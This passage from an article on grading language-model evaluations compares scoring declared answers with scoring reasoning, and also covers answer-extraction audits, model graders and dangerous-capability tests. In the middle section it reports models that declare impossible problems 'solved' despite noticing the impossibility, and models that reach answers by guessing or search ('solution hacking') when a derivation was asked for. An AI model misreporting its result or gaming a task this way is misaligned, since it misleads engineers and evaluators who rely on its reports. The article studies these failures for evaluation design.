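Their results also show the limits of these categories. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, scored only 2.5% on eighth-grade maths. The software failed to extract an answer from only 0.16% of Phi-3's responses, so Powers and colleagues attribute the low score to wrong answers rather than unreadable ones. But the software had several fallback rules, which can return a number that the model never gave as its answer. The prompt may also have been unsuitable for Phi-3. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't read the transcripts needed to rule this out, and they don't treat the score as a measure of the model's ability.

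A report on the worked example could look like this, with an invented breakdown of the 300 wrong marks:

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Marked right | 700 |
| Wrong answers | 262 |
| Extraction failures | 25 |
| Truncated before an answer | 10 |
| Failed or ungraded runs | 3 |
| Score as graded | 70.0% |
| Score after the audit | 72.2% (about 68% to 75%) |
| Contradicting answers, estimated | 15 (about 6 to 34) |

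The report should give these figures for each model, along with how many marks people read and what rules they followed. Liu also recommends publishing the share of runs that reached the grader and the exact version of the grading software. When the software changes, the new scores should come with a list of the marks that changed. In one case Liu examined, regrading with a newer version lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points because the software misread how the original tests had been run. The software gave warnings about individual calls but still printed a score without reporting an error.

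If two models' ranges overlap heavily after an audit, the report should call them tied unless a direct comparison on the same questions shows a difference.

### The case for grading the declared answer

After an audit, the evaluator knows how many declared answers are correct. Whether that is the right thing to measure is a separate decision.

The main argument for grading the declared answer is still that users act on it, and a program that calls a model may read nothing else. Under the grading instructions in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, a wrong selected answer is likewise marked wrong even if a correct argument appears elsewhere.

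Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave models physically impossible mechanics problems and required each reply to include a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". They found that a model can notice the impossibility and still report the problem as solved. Three recent models failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. Giving credit for doubts expressed in the reasoning would hide a failure that could mislead an engineer.

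Declared answers are also easier to grade than reasoning. Powers and colleagues note that reasoning varies widely and may not indicate whether an answer is correct.

However, grading only the final answer can understate a model's ability, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 answers that contradicted its reasoning. It can also reward bad reasoning, which is probably the more serious objection because right answers with flawed reasoning seem to be much more common than such contradictions.

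### Right answers from flawed reasoning

*ConceptARC* is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* had a model attempt 160 of these puzzles three times each, while a second model read only the reasoning and scored whether it showed an understanding of the concept. In 38% of the 480 evaluations, a correct answer followed flawed reasoning or a wrong answer followed a sound understanding. The combined figure doesn't show which was more common, and it depends on the second model's judgment.

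Physics experts found far fewer serious mismatches. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to difficult physics questions. They identified the first false step, if any, in each solution using physicists' labels, a debate between AI models and a final review by the lead author. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step.

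Only two of those 24 lacked a valid argument for the answer. In eight, the model corrected the error or made it in an approach it was only exploring. In seven, the false statement was a side remark, and in another seven, the numerical or algebraic slip was too small to affect the result. In one of the two without a valid argument, the question was how a mute changes the frequency of a violin's resonance. The frequency does go down, but the model argued that the amplitude does.

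#### Shortcuts

A solution can also have no false steps and still avoid the work the question was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this solution hacking in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. The model reaches a correct answer by guessing, numerical search or extending a pattern from a few cases when the question called for a derivation. Using a panel of three AI judges, they found solution hacking in 8.2% to 44.1% of the correct answers from 11 models.

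Counting only correct answers without such shortcuts changes the ranking:

| Model | Accuracy | Correct without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% (1st) | 38.0% (3rd) |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% (2nd) | 41.7% (1st) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% (5th) | 40.4% (2nd) |

Gemini's rise may partly reflect the judging rules. Gemini was on the panel, and no model could judge its own solutions. Flagging a solution from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K3 required two of three judges to agree, but flagging one from Gemini required both of the remaining judges to agree. Gemini probably received fewer flags because of this stricter condition.

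What counts as a shortcut is also debatable. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the number's sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found them. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it replaced the number theory that the problem was supposed to test. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so finding six primes with the right product proves the answer, which is enough for a mathematician who only needs the factors.

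Ren and colleagues then told the three strongest models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to say that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So about five of the eight lost points came from answers that used shortcuts, and the other three came from answers the models could apparently have derived properly.

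#### Why the rates differ so much

Two studies of small models found higher rates than Yeadon and colleagues did. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored the reasoning of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used a program to check every step of a much smaller model's derivations.

| Study | What counted as flawed | Share of correct answers |
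|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | No valid argument for the answer | 1.3% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Any false step | 15.6% |
| Ren and colleagues | A shortcut at the step being tested | 8.2% to 44.1% |
| Puduppully and colleagues, hardest problems | Any step that failed the program's checks | 31.6% |
| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | A reasoning score below 0.8 | 50% to 69% |

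The studies differ in their definitions as well as in their models and questions. Even within the study by Yeadon and colleagues, the rate is 12 times as high if any false step counts. An evaluator who plans to grade derivations therefore has to decide in advance whether to deduct a mark for a corrected slip, a harmless side remark or an unusual method.

Puduppully and colleagues also found evidence that an invalid derivation doesn't prove a model lacks ability. They trained models on problems paired with solutions to other problems. The models learned to write irrelevant derivations, none of which passed the checks, but still answered 82% of problems of familiar difficulty correctly. Most of those were short, and on longer problems accuracy fell to about the level of always answering zero. A derivation score would have been zero throughout, even where the models could clearly find the answer.

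Scoring derivations can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. In the worked example, giving credit for the 15 contradicting answers would raise the corrected score from 72.2% to 73.7%. But if six of the 100 sampled answers marked right were correct but had unsound derivations, about 42 answers would lose credit and the score would fall to 69.5%.

### Can graders judge reasoning reliably?

A grader of reasoning has to check each step, whether or not the final answer is right. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether models do this, using maths solutions that had the expected answer but flawed reasoning. To create the flaws, they removed a necessary fact from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted a step or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as detecting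 the flaw.

The models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves. They also noticed at least 97.4% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, where the answer was enough to show that the solution was flawed. When the reasoning was flawed but the solution gave the expected answer, OpenAI's o1 noticed only 25.2% of the flawed solutions, GPT-5 noticed 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine models, noticed 83.4%.

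The models' written reasoning suggests that they often solved the problem themselves and then confirmed that the answers matched. To test this, the researchers took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and changed only the final answer to a wrong one. The models then rejected 50% to 87% of these solutions, depending on the model.

Some of the flaws are debatable. A teacher might well give full marks to a solution that skips a step, and people detected deleted steps at close to the chance rate. In one circular solution, a student claims that 60 vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks must include 20 trucks, and surrounds this with invented principles. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. Sun and colleagues object that the model credited the student with an equation the student never wrote, but the solution states that equation in words when it says that 20 and its double make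 60.

People in the study caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions that reached the expected answer, only about six percentage points below their success rate at solving problems. That doesn't make them better graders than the best models, because they also marked down 17% of the valid solutions, compared with less than 10% for every model, and they graded only school-level problems.

#### The effect of showing the key

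Giving a grader the answer key raises its measured accuracy without making it better at checking steps. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the physics solutions. Their average balanced accuracy, which weights flawed and sound solutions equally, was 64% without the key and 80% with it. The improvement in finding errors came entirely from solutions with wrong answers. On the 24 solutions with a correct answer but a false step, the models found slightly fewer errors with the key, though the difference could be due to chance.

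Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions when it had no answer key, but only 19% when the researchers presented each solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. A grader could also be given a wrong key in an ordinary evaluation, since 16 of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely came with a wrong or physically unsound reference answer.

#### How far human readers agree

Human experts judge some aspects of a solution more reliably than others. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of readers agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, and only 43% of the time on which step was the first wrong one. A verdict on the whole derivation is therefore more reliable than a score that depends on locating the error.

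The judges that Ren and colleagues used agreed with experts on 75.4% of solutions. They missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found and flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered sound. With these error rates, false alarms would outnumber missed shortcuts whenever the true share of shortcuts was below about 30%, and the judges would report too many. The reported rates may therefore not be lower bounds, although Ren and colleagues conclude that they are. The judges' error rates came from a sample chosen to include many suspected shortcuts, so they may not apply to ordinary responses.

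Scoring the form of an argument does not replace checking its steps. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) labels each sentence as a claim, evidence, a doubt and so on, then scores how well the sequence fits a theory of argument. Across seven models and 39 benchmarks, this score correlated with accuracy at 0.74. But on a set of competition maths problems, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored 0.58, although R1 solved 92% of the problems and Claude solved 32%.

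Evaluators who use a model to grade reasoning should hide the answer key from it and grade the final answer separately. They should also test the model on flawed derivations with correct answers, since a grader that only checks answers will pass all of them. They should include sound derivations too, to measure how often the model reports errors that aren't there. Asking whether the answer depends on an error is more useful than asking whether the derivation contains one. Experts should then read a sample of the verdicts, as in the audit of ordinary marks.

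### Choosing what to score

To measure ability, an evaluator can report the share of declared answers that are correct and the share that are both correct and properly derived. Answers that contradict the model's reasoning should be counted separately, because they suggest an ability that the declared answer doesn't reflect. If nobody can grade the derivations reliably, it helps to choose questions whose answers are hard to guess. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 16% of solutions on PHYBench, where answers are formulas, and in 42% on a set of difficult maths questions. They suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to find by trial and error than formulas.

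An evaluator deciding whether to approve a model for deployment should usually grade the declared answer, using the same prompt, length limit and format that users will have. An answer that contradicts the model's reasoning counts as a failure, and so does a run that crashes. A marking error by the evaluator's software does not count as a failure, unless the product will use the same software to read the model's answers. If people will also rely on the explanation, as in teaching or medical advice, the evaluator should require both the answer and the explanation to be right.

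Tests for dangerous capabilities should be graded more generously, because the more serious mistake is to miss a capability the model has. If a model works out a hazardous procedure correctly and then picks the wrong option, a user who reads the derivation still has the procedure. The evaluator should therefore give credit for a correct result anywhere in the response, even one the model later abandoned, and should rerun failed and truncated attempts. Shortcuts should count too, since a result found by trial and error can do as much harm as one derived from theory. Grading this way will also give credit for some lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice questions. The evaluator should therefore report the result as an upper estimate alongside the ordinary score and have an expert read the responses that account for the difference.
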